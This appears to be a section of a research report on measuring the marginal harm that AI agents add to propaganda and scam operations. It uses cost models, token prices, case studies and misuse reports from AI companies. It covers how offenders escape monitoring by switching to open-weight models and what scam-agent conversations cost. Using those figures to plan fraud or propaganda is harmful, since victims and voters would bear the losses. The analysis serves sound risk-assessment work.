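If offenders can switch models, a company's spending on monitoring for misuse may just move them to another model. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates how much such monitoring could cost a propagandist. In the paper's cost model, a worker reviews posts drafted by a language model and publishes the usable ones. When the company detects misuse, it closes the account, and the worker spends between half an hour and two hours regaining access.

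If a propagandist's only alternative is to write everything by hand, the most that monitoring can cost them in a campaign of ten million posts ranges from under $1 million to about $3.5 million. If they can also use an open-weight model that is 90% as reliable, and both models produce usable posts more than half the time, the maximum falls below $250,000.

It falls because nobody would pay more to stay with the commercial model than it would cost to leave. Say 80% of the commercial model's drafts are usable and 72% of the free model's are. Ten million usable posts then take 12.5 million drafts from the commercial model or about 13.9 million from the free one. With Musser's ranges for wages and working speed, each draft costs about 10 cents on average to produce and review, so switching costs the propagandist roughly $140,000. Once closed accounts cost him more than that, he switches, and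 better monitoring has no further effect. (Musser's sensitivity analysis gives a maximum of $740,000 for a slightly different pair of models, but his formula yields only about $96,000 for them, so the $740,000 is best left unquoted.)

The result depends most on the free model being nearly as good as the commercial one. If only 40% of its drafts were usable, the propagandist would need 25 million of them, and monitoring could cost him up to about $1.25 million before he switched. The result also depends on switching being free. When Musser adds $600 for fine-tuning an open-weight model to match the commercial one, and assumes a 0.1% chance of detection per draft, switching pays off only for campaigns of more than roughly 130,000 posts. The 95% range is 38,000 to 420,000, so small operations might well stay with the commercial model despite the monitoring.

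Musser also assumes that propagandists choose the cheapest method, though he doubts this himself. In 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently by accident, which suggests that their operators had picked a convenient tool and weren't checking its output. Monitoring is more useful against people who are slow to switch models. It can also harm propagandists in a way that Musser's cost model leaves out. If an AI company told a social media platform what it knew, the propagandist might lose hundreds of fake profiles, which take much longer to replace than a login to the company's model.

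For scams, this comparison depends first on whether monitoring detects anything. Gressel and colleagues ran three moderation tools on 250 artificial romance-baiting dialogues that covered first contact and trust-building. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of them and the other two flagged 2% or less, but every flag was a mistake, such as treating a friendly joke as harassment. One of those tools, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of tax scams and 75.6% of e-commerce scams in the same study. The companies' own account monitoring may work better than these tools, which they offer to outside developers. But if it doesn't, tax scammers have a reason to move to an open-weight model, while romance-baiting organisations can keep using their current one. An open-weight baseline for romance-baiting would then describe a switch that nobody has yet had to make.

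### Open releases and the baseline

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to leave that model out of the baseline. Otherwise it could argue that the agent adds nothing to what is public, because anyone can run it once the weights are public. The same argument would apply to any model, however dangerous. The developer should compare its model with the best open-weight model published by someone else.

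An assessment could also compare publishing the weights with offering the same model as a supervised service. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this baseline, but warn against assuming that a closed release is safe without checking how well its safeguards work. If the service would stop most tax scams but hardly any romance-baiting, publishing the weights would add much more to the harm from tax scams than to the harm from romance-baiting, at least where scammers have no other suitable model.

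The problem is subtler for companies that offer both kinds of model. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Google DeepMind published those of Gemma 4 in April 2026. Suppose a company's own open-weight model was the best available, and the company cited it as the reason its commercial agent added little risk. This would be correct for the decision about the commercial agent, because the company can no longer withdraw the open-weight model. But it would be misleading as an account of the company's total effect on fraud, because the company would be using one of its products to discount the risk from another. OpenAI's clause on marginal risk avoids this, at least on paper, because it covers only other developers' models.

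The harm from an open release is hard to judge on the day of release because the release can't be undone. A developer can stop further downloads from the sites it works with, as Kapoor and colleagues note, but people can still share existing copies.

Suppose a commercial agent already lets offenders take $10 million a year when someone publishes an open-weight agent that would let them take $9.8 million. If they gain nothing from combining the two, the open-weight agent adds no harm that day, because offenders already have something better. A year later, the company behind the commercial agent learns to recognise scam conversations and blocks them all. Offenders switch to the open-weight agent, and losses fall to $9.8 million. Without the open release, they would have gone back to assisted operators and losses would have fallen to $9 million, so the release now costs victims $800,000 a year.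 If the company had a 50% chance of developing such a block, the expected cost of the release from that point was $400,000 a year. An assessment based only on conditions on release day would have put it at zero.

The release also raises the baseline for every later assessment. Another company that launches an agent with $10 million in total harm will now subtract $9.8 million instead of $9 million, and report a marginal harm of $200,000 instead of $1 million. That figure is correct for the company's own decision. But the $800,000 in harm that the open-weight agent made possible won't appear in any assessment unless someone attributed it to that agent when it came out. Harm accumulates this way under any moving baseline, though here no company or regulator can reverse it by withdrawing a product.

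The amount an agent built on an open-weight model can take may change over time, even though the weights remain available. Banks and dating apps can learn to recognise what a particular agent does, so one that could take $9.8 million in 2026 might take only $6 million in 2028. But offenders may also improve an old model with better software and more fine-tuning, and its developer can no longer add safeguards to the copies they hold. An analyst should therefore re-estimate the open-weight baseline for each assessment, using the defences and software of that date.

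## Calculating cost under each baseline

An agent's effect on costs is easier to calculate than its effect on victims or voters, because it depends on wages, working speeds and prices rather than on how people react. Musser's cost model of influence operations, the source of the monitoring estimates above, provides a simple method that also works for scams with some changes.

### Musser's equation

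The model has five inputs:

- w, a worker's hourly wage
- L, the number of posts a worker writes per hour without AI
- IC, the inference cost, meaning the price of having a model produce one draft
- α, how many times faster a worker can prompt for and review a draft than write a post
- p, the share of drafts that are usable, if necessary after a light edit

An unaided worker's post costs w/L. An assisted worker spends w/(αL) on reviewing each draft and IC on producing it, and needs 1/p drafts on average to get one that is usable:

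cost of an assisted post = (w/(αL) + IC) / p

Inference usually costs much less than the worker's time. If we leave it out, AI saves money when 1/(αp) < 1, or α > 1/p, where p is the share of drafts that are usable and α is how many times faster the worker reviews a draft than writes a post. If half the drafts are usable, each post takes two drafts on average, so reviewing has to be more than twice as fast as writing. α and p also affect each other, since a worker who edits drafts more heavily can use more of them but reviews fewer per hour.

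Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from reporting on Russian propaganda offices. For α he used a range of 2 to 10, based on studies of programmers, because nobody had measured it for propagandists. He then drew 10,000 random combinations of these values. A post written without AI cost $0.44 on average, and AI started to save money once about 25% of its drafts were usable (95% interval 12% to 51%). If 75% were usable, an office would save about $3 million on ten million posts (95% interval $430,000 to $9.4 million). A highly reliable model could cut the cost of content by up to 70%.

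The $0.44 average covers two kinds of office with very different costs per post. Cyber Front Z, which appears to have links to the Internet Research Agency, offered a reporter $1.41 to $2.78 an hour in 2022 and expected 20 to 25 comments an hour, or about 6 to 14 cents each. At the Internet Research Agency in 2014, pay averaged roughly $3.62 to $5.44 an hour and its Twitter staff wrote about five or six posts an hour, or between 58 cents and $1.09 each. Musser drew wages and output independently, so his average falls between the two offices' costs and matches neither. An analyst who knows which kind of office is involved should use that office's own figures.

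### One million posts

Suppose an office needs a million usable posts, with w/L = $0.44, α = 5, IC = $0.01 and p = 0.5. An agent publishes all its drafts without review, so each usable post costs only IC/p. The open-weight agent has the same inference cost, but we assume only 40% of its posts are usable.

| Method | Cost per usable post | Total cost | Commercial agent's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
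| Unaided staff | $0.44 | $440,000 | $420,000 |
| Assisted staff | ($0.088 + $0.01) / 0.5 = $0.196 | $196,000 | $176,000 |
| Open-weight agent | $0.01 / 0.4 = $0.025 | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| Commercial agent | $0.01 / 0.5 = $0.02 | $20,000 | – |

The same agent therefore saves $420,000, $176,000 or $5,000, depending on the baseline. Of the $420,000, staff with AI tools could have saved $244,000 without handing over any decisions. The other $176,000 is the reviewers' wages.

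These figures assume that unusable posts do no damage. To get a million usable posts, the commercial agent also publishes a million unusable ones, and the open-weight agent publishes 1.5 million. Musser thinks publishing unusable posts could work for a campaign that only wants to distract people, where the quality of each post hardly matters. In other campaigns, a bad post might expose the account that published it. If one unusable post in a thousand gets an account deleted and a replacement costs $50, each unusable post costs the office 5 cents on average. That brings the commercial agent's total to $70,000 and the open-weight agent's to $100,000. The commercial agent's savings under the three baselines become $370,000, $126,000 and $30,000.

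So damage from bad posts reduces the commercial agent's value relative to human staff and increases it relative to the open-weight agent, whose weaker model makes more mistakes. If the damage exceeded 17.6 cents per unusable post, the office would do better to have staff review the commercial model's drafts, but it would then no longer be running an agent in the sense used here.

Setting up an agent also costs money. If set-up cost $50,000, the office would recover that after about 119,000 usable posts compared with unaided staff, or 284,000 compared with assisted staff. Most of the set-up cost cancels out in the open-weight comparison because both agents need nearly the same software.

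### Token prices in 2026

Companies charge for inference by the token, which is often a word or part of one. In 2023, Musser estimated that a 40-token post cost up to $0.0024 on a commercial service. He allowed for ten times as much for a propagandist who ran the model himself. The one cent used above is near the middle of the resulting range.

Prices have fallen a lot since then. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of its three GPT-5.6 models, at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens from 30 July. At those prices, a 40-token post with a 500-token prompt costs about $0.00015. Doubleword, which hosts open-weight models, charges $0.09 and $0.18 for a version of DeepSeek V4-Flash, so the same post costs about $0.00005.

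At these prices, a million usable posts cost roughly $300 from the commercial agent and $130 from the open-weight one. The commercial agent's $5,000 saving has become a loss of about $170, even though fewer of the open-weight agent's posts are usable. The saving over assisted staff is still $176,000 if both use the same model, because their inference costs cancel out.

But besides writing posts, an agent may read the news, look through replies and decide whom to answer. If it reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000 for each draft, the tokens cost about half a cent with Luna. OpenAI also charges 2.5 cents per web search for some models, so one search per draft at that price would cost about five times as much as the tokens. The tokens and search together cost 3 cents a draft, or $60,000 for a million usable posts. An analyst who updated the token price but assumed that the agent only wrote posts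 would estimate $300.

Long conversations also add to the cost because a model normally rereads the earlier messages before each reply. If every turn adds the same amount of text, ten times as many turns require nearly a hundred times as much reading. *Your Token Is Gone* (Xing, Wang and Yu, 2026) proposes exploiting this by giving suspected scam agents harmless tasks that never end. In one test, a group of four cooperating agents worked on an unsolved mathematics problem while an auditor agent kept rejecting the answer. The group used 249,813 tokens in 15 rounds, which would cost between 5 and 30 cents at Luna's prices. To cost an offender a significant amount, this defence would need a great many rounds or an offender using a much more expensive model.

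### Varying the inputs

The next table returns to the inputs of the million-post example and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Saving over unaided staff | Saving over assisted staff | Saving over open-weight agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $420,000 | $176,000 | $5,000 |
| An unaided post costs $0.10 | $80,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 |
| Review is only twice as fast as writing | $420,000 | $440,000 | $5,000 |
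| Review is ten times as fast as writing | $420,000 | $88,000 | $5,000 |
| Only 10% of the open-weight agent's posts are usable | $420,000 | $176,000 | $80,000 |
| Both agents cost $0.10 per draft, but staff tools still cost $0.01 | $240,000 | −$4,000 | $50,000 |

The agent is much cheaper than unaided staff under every change in the table. This saving would disappear if staff were cheap and the agent expensive. For example, a million usable posts would cost $200,000 with an agent at $0.10 per draft, but only $100,000 with staff at $0.10 per post.

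The saving over assisted staff is much less certain because it depends mostly on α, and the evidence for α comes from programming. If review is only twice as fast as writing, the assisted staff cost $460,000, which is more than they would cost without AI. A sensible office would then stop using the tool, and the realistic saving would be $420,000 instead of $440,000.

The saving over the open-weight agent doesn't depend on wages, so research on propagandists' pay won't help estimate it. The saving stays small unless the open-weight model is much worse, drafts are expensive or bad posts do damage. Confidence in a small figure should therefore come from testing the open-weight model on the task.

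### The cost of a scam conversation

For scams, the unit of work is a conversation, and short ones are already very cheap. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), ten models played a seller who offers free patio furniture and asks for a delivery fee of up to $70 in advance. In 1,200 simulated conversations, 737 buyers paid. The seller's side cost about 13 cents per payment on Claude Opus 5.5, which rarely took the money, and under half a cent on four of the cheaper models, which is less than the cost of nine seconds of labor at $2 an hour.

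The buyers were models too, and Squire warns against using their payment rate to estimate how often people would pay. But even if only one real buyer in a thousand paid, the cheaper models would cost less than $5 per payment. Squire left out the costs of creating marketplace accounts and moving the money, which would probably be far larger.

A romance-baiting conversation takes much more work. Suppose it lasts six weeks and the agent sends 40 replies a day. Gressel and colleagues used 30 to 50 turns a day in the artificial dialogues they created to test moderation tools. Their agent reread only its daily summaries, the last 20 messages from earlier days, and that day's new messages. If each reply takes three calls to a model, and each call reads 8,000 tokens and writes 100, the whole conversation uses about 40.8 million tokens, almost all of them for reading.

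Providers often cache text that a model has recently read and charge less when the model reads it again. In 2026, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed V4-Flash's price for cached text at a fiftieth of its normal reading price. The estimates below use the later prices in *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price* and OpenAI's prices for Luna and for Terra, its mid-range GPT-5.6 model.

| Model | Cost of a six-week conversation |
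|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak, with 90% of reading cached | $1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak, without caching | $6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, without caching | $9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, without caching | $87 |

As a check, *Game of Phones* (2026) estimates a cost of $0.10 to $0.30 per conversation for a bot that wastes phone scammers' time by keeping them talking. The bot also makes three model calls per turn, and DeepSeek's conversations ran to about 42 turns. At that length, 1,680 replies would make up about 40 conversations and cost $4 to $12.

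The cost of the human alternative is harder to find. No reliable figure for what scam compounds spend on each worker seems to be public, so the calculation here uses an assumed $120 a week, meant to cover food, housing, guards and recruitment. Over six weeks, the worker costs $720. If he handles 20 conversations at once without AI, each conversation costs $36. If AI tools let him handle 30, each costs $24, leaving aside the small cost of the tools.

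The agent is therefore cheaper than an unaided worker if it costs less than $36 per conversation, and cheaper than an assisted worker if it costs less than $24. At 40.8 million tokens per conversation, $24 is about 59 cents per million tokens. Luna averages about 21 cents per million on this mix of reading and writing, and Terra averages $2.12. Luna costs about $2 more per conversation than the uncached DeepSeek agent.

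These break-even prices depend on the date. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), Luna's price fell by roughly 80% in July, so the same conversation would have cost about $43 the day before the cut. On these assumptions, Luna went from being more expensive than even an unaided worker to being much cheaper than an assisted one. The insiders who said trafficked labour cost less than model access may have been right in 2025 but wrong by August 2026, if the cheaper models can hold a convincing conversation for six weeks.

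The assumption about staff matters just as much. If a worker costs $60 a week and handles 50 conversations, the break-even falls to $7, which is below Luna's cost. At $300 a week and 20 conversations, it rises to $90, and even Terra is slightly cheaper than the worker. The cheapest DeepSeek estimate is below the worker's cost in all these cases, but whether the OpenAI models are cheaper depends on the staffing assumption.

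These calculations also assume that the agent and the worker are equally successful. If the agent won over 4% of its targets and an assisted worker 6%, as in the earlier invented example, the break-even price for the same number of victims would fall from $24 to $16. If a victim loses $8,000 on average, the two-point gap costs the organisation $160 per conversation, while using Luna saves it $15. An organisation that is short of suitable targets would earn more by keeping the worker. One with more targets than its staff can talk to might switch anyway, because the agent still brings in about $320 per conversation for $9.

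### From a saving to added harm

Musser's model leaves out the costs of accounts and distribution, an omission that Kapoor and colleagues objected to. An estimate for scams would likewise need to include the costs of fake profiles, specialists and money laundering.

Costs that are the same whoever writes the posts don't affect the dollar saving, but they lower the percentage saving. If accounts and distribution added 50 cents to every usable post in the example, unaided staff would cost $940,000 and the commercial agent $520,000. The saving would still be $420,000, but it would fall from 95% of the cost of unaided staff to 45%. Costs that depend on who writes the posts change the dollar saving too. If platforms caught the agent's accounts so often that its accounts and distribution cost $1 per usable post, the agent would cost $1.02 million, more than unaided staff.

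Even a real saving does not by itself increase harm, because the offender may keep the money. In the invented scam organisation, the 174 people who handle conversations would cost about $1.1 million a year at $120 a week each. If agents did the same work for $100,000, the organisation would save about $1 million, but its victims' losses would stay at $8 million.

The offender might instead expand its output. With the $196,000 that assisted staff cost, the propaganda office could buy 9.8 million usable posts from the commercial agent instead of one million. But if it also had to pay 50 cents per usable post for accounts and distribution in both cases, the total budget for assisted staff would be $696,000, which would buy only 1.34 million posts from the agent. As with the 500-account office, persuasion would probably grow by less than the number of posts.

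The scam organisation may not be short of money. One of its specialists takes $800,000 a year from 100 victims, so the organisation would presumably have hired more specialists already if it could find them. Cheaper conversations could also make poorer victims worth pursuing, which would widen the range of people targeted as well as lower the cost of the existing crime.

Third, the offender may use AI to improve quality. Musser points out that repeated text and clumsy translations have often exposed influence operations, and that language models are less prone to both. The offender could spend as much as before and get more convincing accounts. Harm would then rise while costs stayed the same, so a comparison of costs would not show the increase.

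For the part of the harm that comes from reinvested savings, an analyst can use:

added harm = saving × share reinvested × extra harm per dollar reinvested

If the scam organisation saved $1 million, reinvested 30% and took another $2 from victims for each dollar it reinvested, the added harm would be $600,000 a year, or 7.5% of its $8 million. If it reinvested nothing, the added harm would be zero. The saving, the share reinvested and the return on each reinvested dollar all depend on the baseline. A saving of $5,000 over an open-weight agent can't pay for much expansion, whatever the share and the return are.

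The last input is the hardest to estimate, but phishing data give a reason not to assume it is large. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, found no notable rise in phishing reports to the FBI in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Figures from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, rose gradually until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly. The group attributed the drop to the closure of a service that gave out free web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails was probably not what limited phishing. They acknowledge that offenders may just have been slow to adopt AI, and counts of reports don't show how much victims lost. Still, the closure seems to have affected phishing far more than the availability of cheap AI-written emails did.

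Some offenders may not want the saving. Musser speculates that a government office whose status depends on its number of staff could resist a tool that replaces them. A private firm paid to run influence operations would have a stronger reason to adopt it. If the firm charged its client the same price as before, its profits would rise, and voters might see the same amount of propaganda as without the agent.

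## Checking the estimate against real operations

Experiments and cost calculations leave out much of what limits a real offender, such as closed accounts, a shortage of launderers and managers who resist change. Data from real operations reflect all of these limits. But nobody assigns AI to offenders at random, so the operations that use it may differ from the rest in ways that also affect how much money they take or how many people they reach.

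### A propaganda site before and after AI

One way to get a baseline is to compare a single operation before and after it adopted AI. DC Weekly, a website in a Russian-linked influence operation, posed as an American news outlet. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, DC Weekly copied stories almost word for word, mostly from the hyperpartisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From then on, the operators used a language model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media with the slant they wanted. The researchers could date the change because the wording suddenly became original, and one of that day's articles included a notice that GPT-3 had generated it.

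After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during its earlier, busier period. Wack and colleagues chose that period because output had dropped sharply in the two months before the change, and a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the increase.

Cheaper writing does not easily explain the increase, because the site had been copying its articles and so had spent little on writing. AI may have helped in other ways. The model scored source articles for importance, which could have sped up selection, and it could slant mainstream stories that the operators could not have used unchanged. The operators may also have hired more people that September. Wack and colleagues had no data on the site's costs and say they cannot rule out other internal changes.

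The researchers also measured the range of topics by calculating each article's entropy, which is low when an article sticks to one topic and higher when it mixes several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, so the typical article mixed more topics. This doesn't show that the site as a whole covered more topics, because a site with one single-topic article on each of 28 topics would score zero. The wider range of sources is better evidence of breadth.

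The news also changed, because Hamas attacked Israel 17 days after the switch. The site's articles scored higher for mentions of guns and crime, and the increase remained after the researchers controlled for coverage of Israel and Ukraine. That adjustment doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of taking more stories from Fox News.

To test persuasiveness, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, using ten from each period. Both sets moved readers towards the articles' claims. The older articles did so slightly more, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. Partisan and state media wrote the older articles, so the AI was compared with fairly strong human writing. But ten articles are a small sample of a period's output, and the standard errors don't account for chance in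 which ten the researchers drew.

None of these results measures harm. Most of the articles were there to make the site look genuine, while the operation used the site to spread more than a dozen invented stories. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated one of those stories, about Ukraine's president buying yachts. Adding more background articles might make such a story more believable, but surely not 2.4 times as harmful. CyberScoop's *Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience* reported that a long-running Kremlin campaign was also using AI to create fake news sites but was not reaching many people.

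The study's baseline is the same site before it used AI, so it doesn't compare the site with an operation that lacked AI in the same weeks. Suppose similar sites without AI had published 1.5 times as much that autumn because there was more war news. Then AI and any other changes inside DC Weekly would account for a 1.6-fold increase (2.4 / 1.5) instead of a 2.4-fold one.

### The claim that AI makes fraud 4.5 times more profitable

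Another approach is to compare offenders who use AI with offenders who don't. In March 2026, INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI-enhanced fraud "is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods". (Microsoft's 4.5-fold increase in phishing clicks is unrelated.) The underlying report, INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026), is more careful, calling the number an estimate and citing Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments.

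Chainalysis presented the underlying data to a US Senate committee in January. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026) reports that scams with visible cryptocurrency payments to Chinese AI vendors took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for scams without them. These figures are revenue, not profit. A scam that took $3.2 million and spent $2.8 million would make less profit than one that took $719,000 and spent $200,000.

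The claim changed further as others repeated it. Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* presented it as something investigators believe. Rozana Spokesman's *Global Fraud Losses Hit USD 442 Billion* reported that AI-driven fraud was 4.5 times more dangerous, partly because it could operate autonomously. The Chainalysis data contain nothing about autonomy, because the vendors sold face-swap software, deepfake tools and language models. INTERPOL's announcement may have caused the confusion by mentioning "agentic AI" in the same bullet point. INTERPOL's report cites a different source for the agentic AI claim, Anthropic's threat report of August 2025. The attack INTERPOL describes there involves breaking into systems, choosing valuable data and demanding a ransom, which is extortion rather than a scam an agent would run by chatting to a victim.

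The comparison group is also a poor stand-in for a world without AI. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels that Chainalysis can't see. ForkLog still described the $719,000 as the takings "without AI tools". A compound whose staff use ChatGPT every day, as the insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues did, would fall into the comparison group unless it also paid one of the AI vendors in cryptocurrency.

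Selection is probably a bigger problem. Large, well-run organisations can afford more tools, and they would take more money than small ones even if the tools did nothing. In the following invented example, AI has no effect.

| Size of scam | Number | Takings per scam | Number that buy AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | $5 million | 60 |
| Small | 900 | $500,000 | 45 |

A large scam takes $5 million and a small one $500,000, whether or not it buys the tools. But the 105 buyers take $3.07 million each on average and the 895 others take $701,000, so the buyers appear to earn 4.4 times as much. Comparing scams of the same size would show no difference between buyers and non-buyers.

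Detection can produce the same pattern, because Chainalysis has more chances to spot a payment to an AI vendor when a scam makes thousands of payments. Some small scams that bought AI will therefore be misclassified as non-users.

Other figures in the testimony suggest that the size of the operations explains much of the gap. By the same kind of comparison, scams that use phishing kits are "688 times more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and those that buy social media accounts in bulk are 238 times more effective. The phishing kit figure probably reflects that serious operations are more likely than casual ones to buy kits, since a kit alone is unlikely to multiply a scam's takings by 688.

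The AI-linked scams also received about nine times as many transfers a day (35.1 against 3.89) and had about nine times the median daily revenue ($4,838 against $518). Dividing revenue by transfers gives $138 per transfer for the AI-linked scams and $133 for the others. This calculation is rough because it divides a median by an average, but it suggests that the AI-linked scams earned more by collecting more payments, not larger ones. Either AI or more staff could have helped them handle more victims.

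### Could someone have made the deepfakes without AI?

Analysts can also take known uses of AI one at a time and ask what the same people could have done without it. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the marginal-risk framework, and Arvind Narayanan did this in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in December 2024. They examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. In 39 cases they found no intent to deceive, as when a candidate with laryngitis used a cloned voice to read out his typed messages. For each of the other 39, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars.

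Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI hadn't changed political misinformation much. Cheap fakes, such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, were already common. One list of misinformation about the 2024 US election contained seven times as many cheap fakes as AI fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan also think the false claims people accept are mostly ones that fit what they already believe, so a larger supply of fakes competes for the same audience.

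The review uses unaided operators as its baseline, and its conclusion is convincing for single recordings. The best-known case was a robocall in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact, the magician who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. If a voice impersonator would have charged $300, AI cut the cost by more than 99% but saved only $299. That saving hardly matters to a political consultant willing to risk a $6 million fine.

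The difference in cost per recording would matter for an agent that makes 10,000 different recordings, each tailored to one voter. They would cost $3 million at $300 each and $10,000 at $1 each. A reviewer who judged them one by one would find that someone could have made each of them cheaply without AI, and would miss that nobody could have afforded all of them. Similarly, a person could have written any single message in a six-week romance-baiting scam, so a reviewer who judges case by case will almost always find that an agent wasn't necessary. Reviewers need to assess the whole operation.

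Another problem is that the review covers what someone could have done without AI, but a baseline should describe what they would have done. A prankster who used a $1 tool might not have bothered to find and pay an impersonator if the tool hadn't been available.

WIRED's database could include only cases that somebody had noticed, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it may have many gaps. A comparable list from the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries, though it covered a slightly longer period. AI-written text is probably the largest gap, because it leaves fewer obvious traces than a fake video. WIRED also overcounted in one case, listing a video of a hired actor as AI-generated.

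Later research disputes the explanation more than the finding. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers, political consultants and other creators often make their use of AI obvious or promotional to limit legal and reputational risks. It contrasts this with the view that cost, quality and distribution limit deepfakes. If fear of lawsuits is the main restraint, it will restrain a domestic campaign far more than a propaganda office in another country, and the calm elections of 2024 would be weaker evidence for forecasting what the foreign office will do.

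The evidence from 2025 is thinner. *The robots are trying to destroy democracy, but first, a typo*, a blog post by endhitz, summarises a review by the research centre CETaS. According to the summary, a Russian-funded network paid people to post propaganda using ChatGPT before Moldova's election. If that is right, these people were assisted operators, and the network still needed to pay them.

### What AI companies report about misuse

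AI companies publish reports on the offenders they catch using their models. These reports can draw on the offenders' prompts and internal memos, which outside researchers rarely see. According to WSFL's *‘Evolution, not revolution’*, OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since early 2024. Michael Flossman, who leads its threat intelligence engineering team, said the company had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" in every case.

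The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't measure marginal harm. Victims could lose far more to an organisation even if its only gain was holding 300 conversations instead of 20.

OpenAI also rates the impact of influence operations on a six-level scale. In October 2026, it gave an operation a five for the first time, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. Russian operators had set up a fake research centre for Latin America and hired local staff, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators also claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. News of one event reached Poland, where a member of the European Parliament responded by proposing an entry ban on the nationalist's supporters.

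The rating of five describes the whole operation, so it is closer to absolute than to marginal risk. According to KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work. They could probably have carried out most of the operation without ChatGPT. But two China-linked operations that OpenAI disclosed in June used the model to produce their posts and cartoons, and had little or no real-world effect, according to HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says* (2026). Three operations can't establish a pattern, but they show that an operation's impact is a bad guide to how much AI contributed.

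Offenders' memos can exaggerate how well their campaigns worked. The Russian operators asked the model to find incidents they could take credit for, and Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* mentions internal reports with misleading calculations that inflated the campaigns' effectiveness. An analyst who took such memos at face value would overestimate the harm.

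Press accounts of OpenAI's reports from February, June and October 2026 describe eleven operations, and no agent appears to have run any of them from start to finish. The closest was a dating scam aimed at men in Indonesia, which Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) calls semi-automated. Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026) says victims first talked to a supposed virtual receptionist, and then people assisted by ChatGPT took over on Telegram. The network handled hundreds of targets at a time and claimed to take thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this.

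Finding no agent-run operations among eleven is weak evidence that they are rare. Even if the eleven were a random sample, agents could still be running up to 24% of all operations (95% confidence). The eleven aren't a random sample, because OpenAI sees only its own users and reports only those it catches. For example, Infobae describes a Chinese influence operation with hundreds of staff that used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen alongside ChatGPT.

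The automated part of an operation may be the part that OpenAI can't see. WSFL mentions accounts that used ChatGPT to adjust a phishing system that would eventually run on DeepSeek. Euromaidan Press' *Putin’s trolls return with AI-powered media fakes* (2025) relays findings by the security company Recorded Future about CopyCop, a Russian network that launched more than 200 websites in 2025. CopyCop did this with its own copies of models based on Meta's Llama 3, so no AI company could have seen the prompts.

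To illustrate the resulting error with invented numbers, suppose 100 assisted operations all use one company's service, while 20 operations are run by agents, eight on that service and 12 on open-weight models. The company catches 40 of the assisted operations and two of the eight agent-run ones on its service. It would report that agents run about 5% of operations, when the true share is about 17%. The company could instead overestimate the share if agents are easier to catch, for instance because they send so many messages.

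Anthropic's and Google's reports on the misuse of their own models have the same limitation. Adding up the companies' case counts wouldn't solve it, because an operation that uses several models may be counted more than once, and an operation that uses only its own copy of a model won't be counted at all.

### Rising losses and better data

Total fraud losses have grown during the same years as AI, but this doesn't show that AI caused the growth. INTERPOL notes that US losses rose from nearly $4 billion in 2020 to $16.6 billion in 2024. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, and over the same period scam compounds expanded and victims may have become more likely to report losses. Singapore's losses fell in 2025 while AI tools were improving, but police and banks may have stopped more scams, so the fall doesn't show that AI is harmless.

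Some totals also grow because investigators keep finding old crimes. Burns Koven reports that Chainalysis had identified $14 billion in cryptocurrency scams for 2025 and expected the figure to pass $17 billion as it discovered more. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) says the company's annual estimates of all illicit cryptocurrency activity had grown by an average of 25% between one report and the next. An analyst who compared a new estimate with an old one that Chainalysis had already raised could miss a real increase of that size.

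A better test compares organisations that adopted agents, at known dates, with similar organisations that hadn't yet done so. Suppose two groups of organisations each take an average of $8 million a year, and one group adopts agents. A year later, the adopters average $10.4 million, up 30%, and the others average $9.2 million. The adopters would probably have reached about $9.2 million without agents, so the agents added about $1.2 million, or 13% of that baseline. This is the gain over whatever the comparison group uses, which may already include chatbots.

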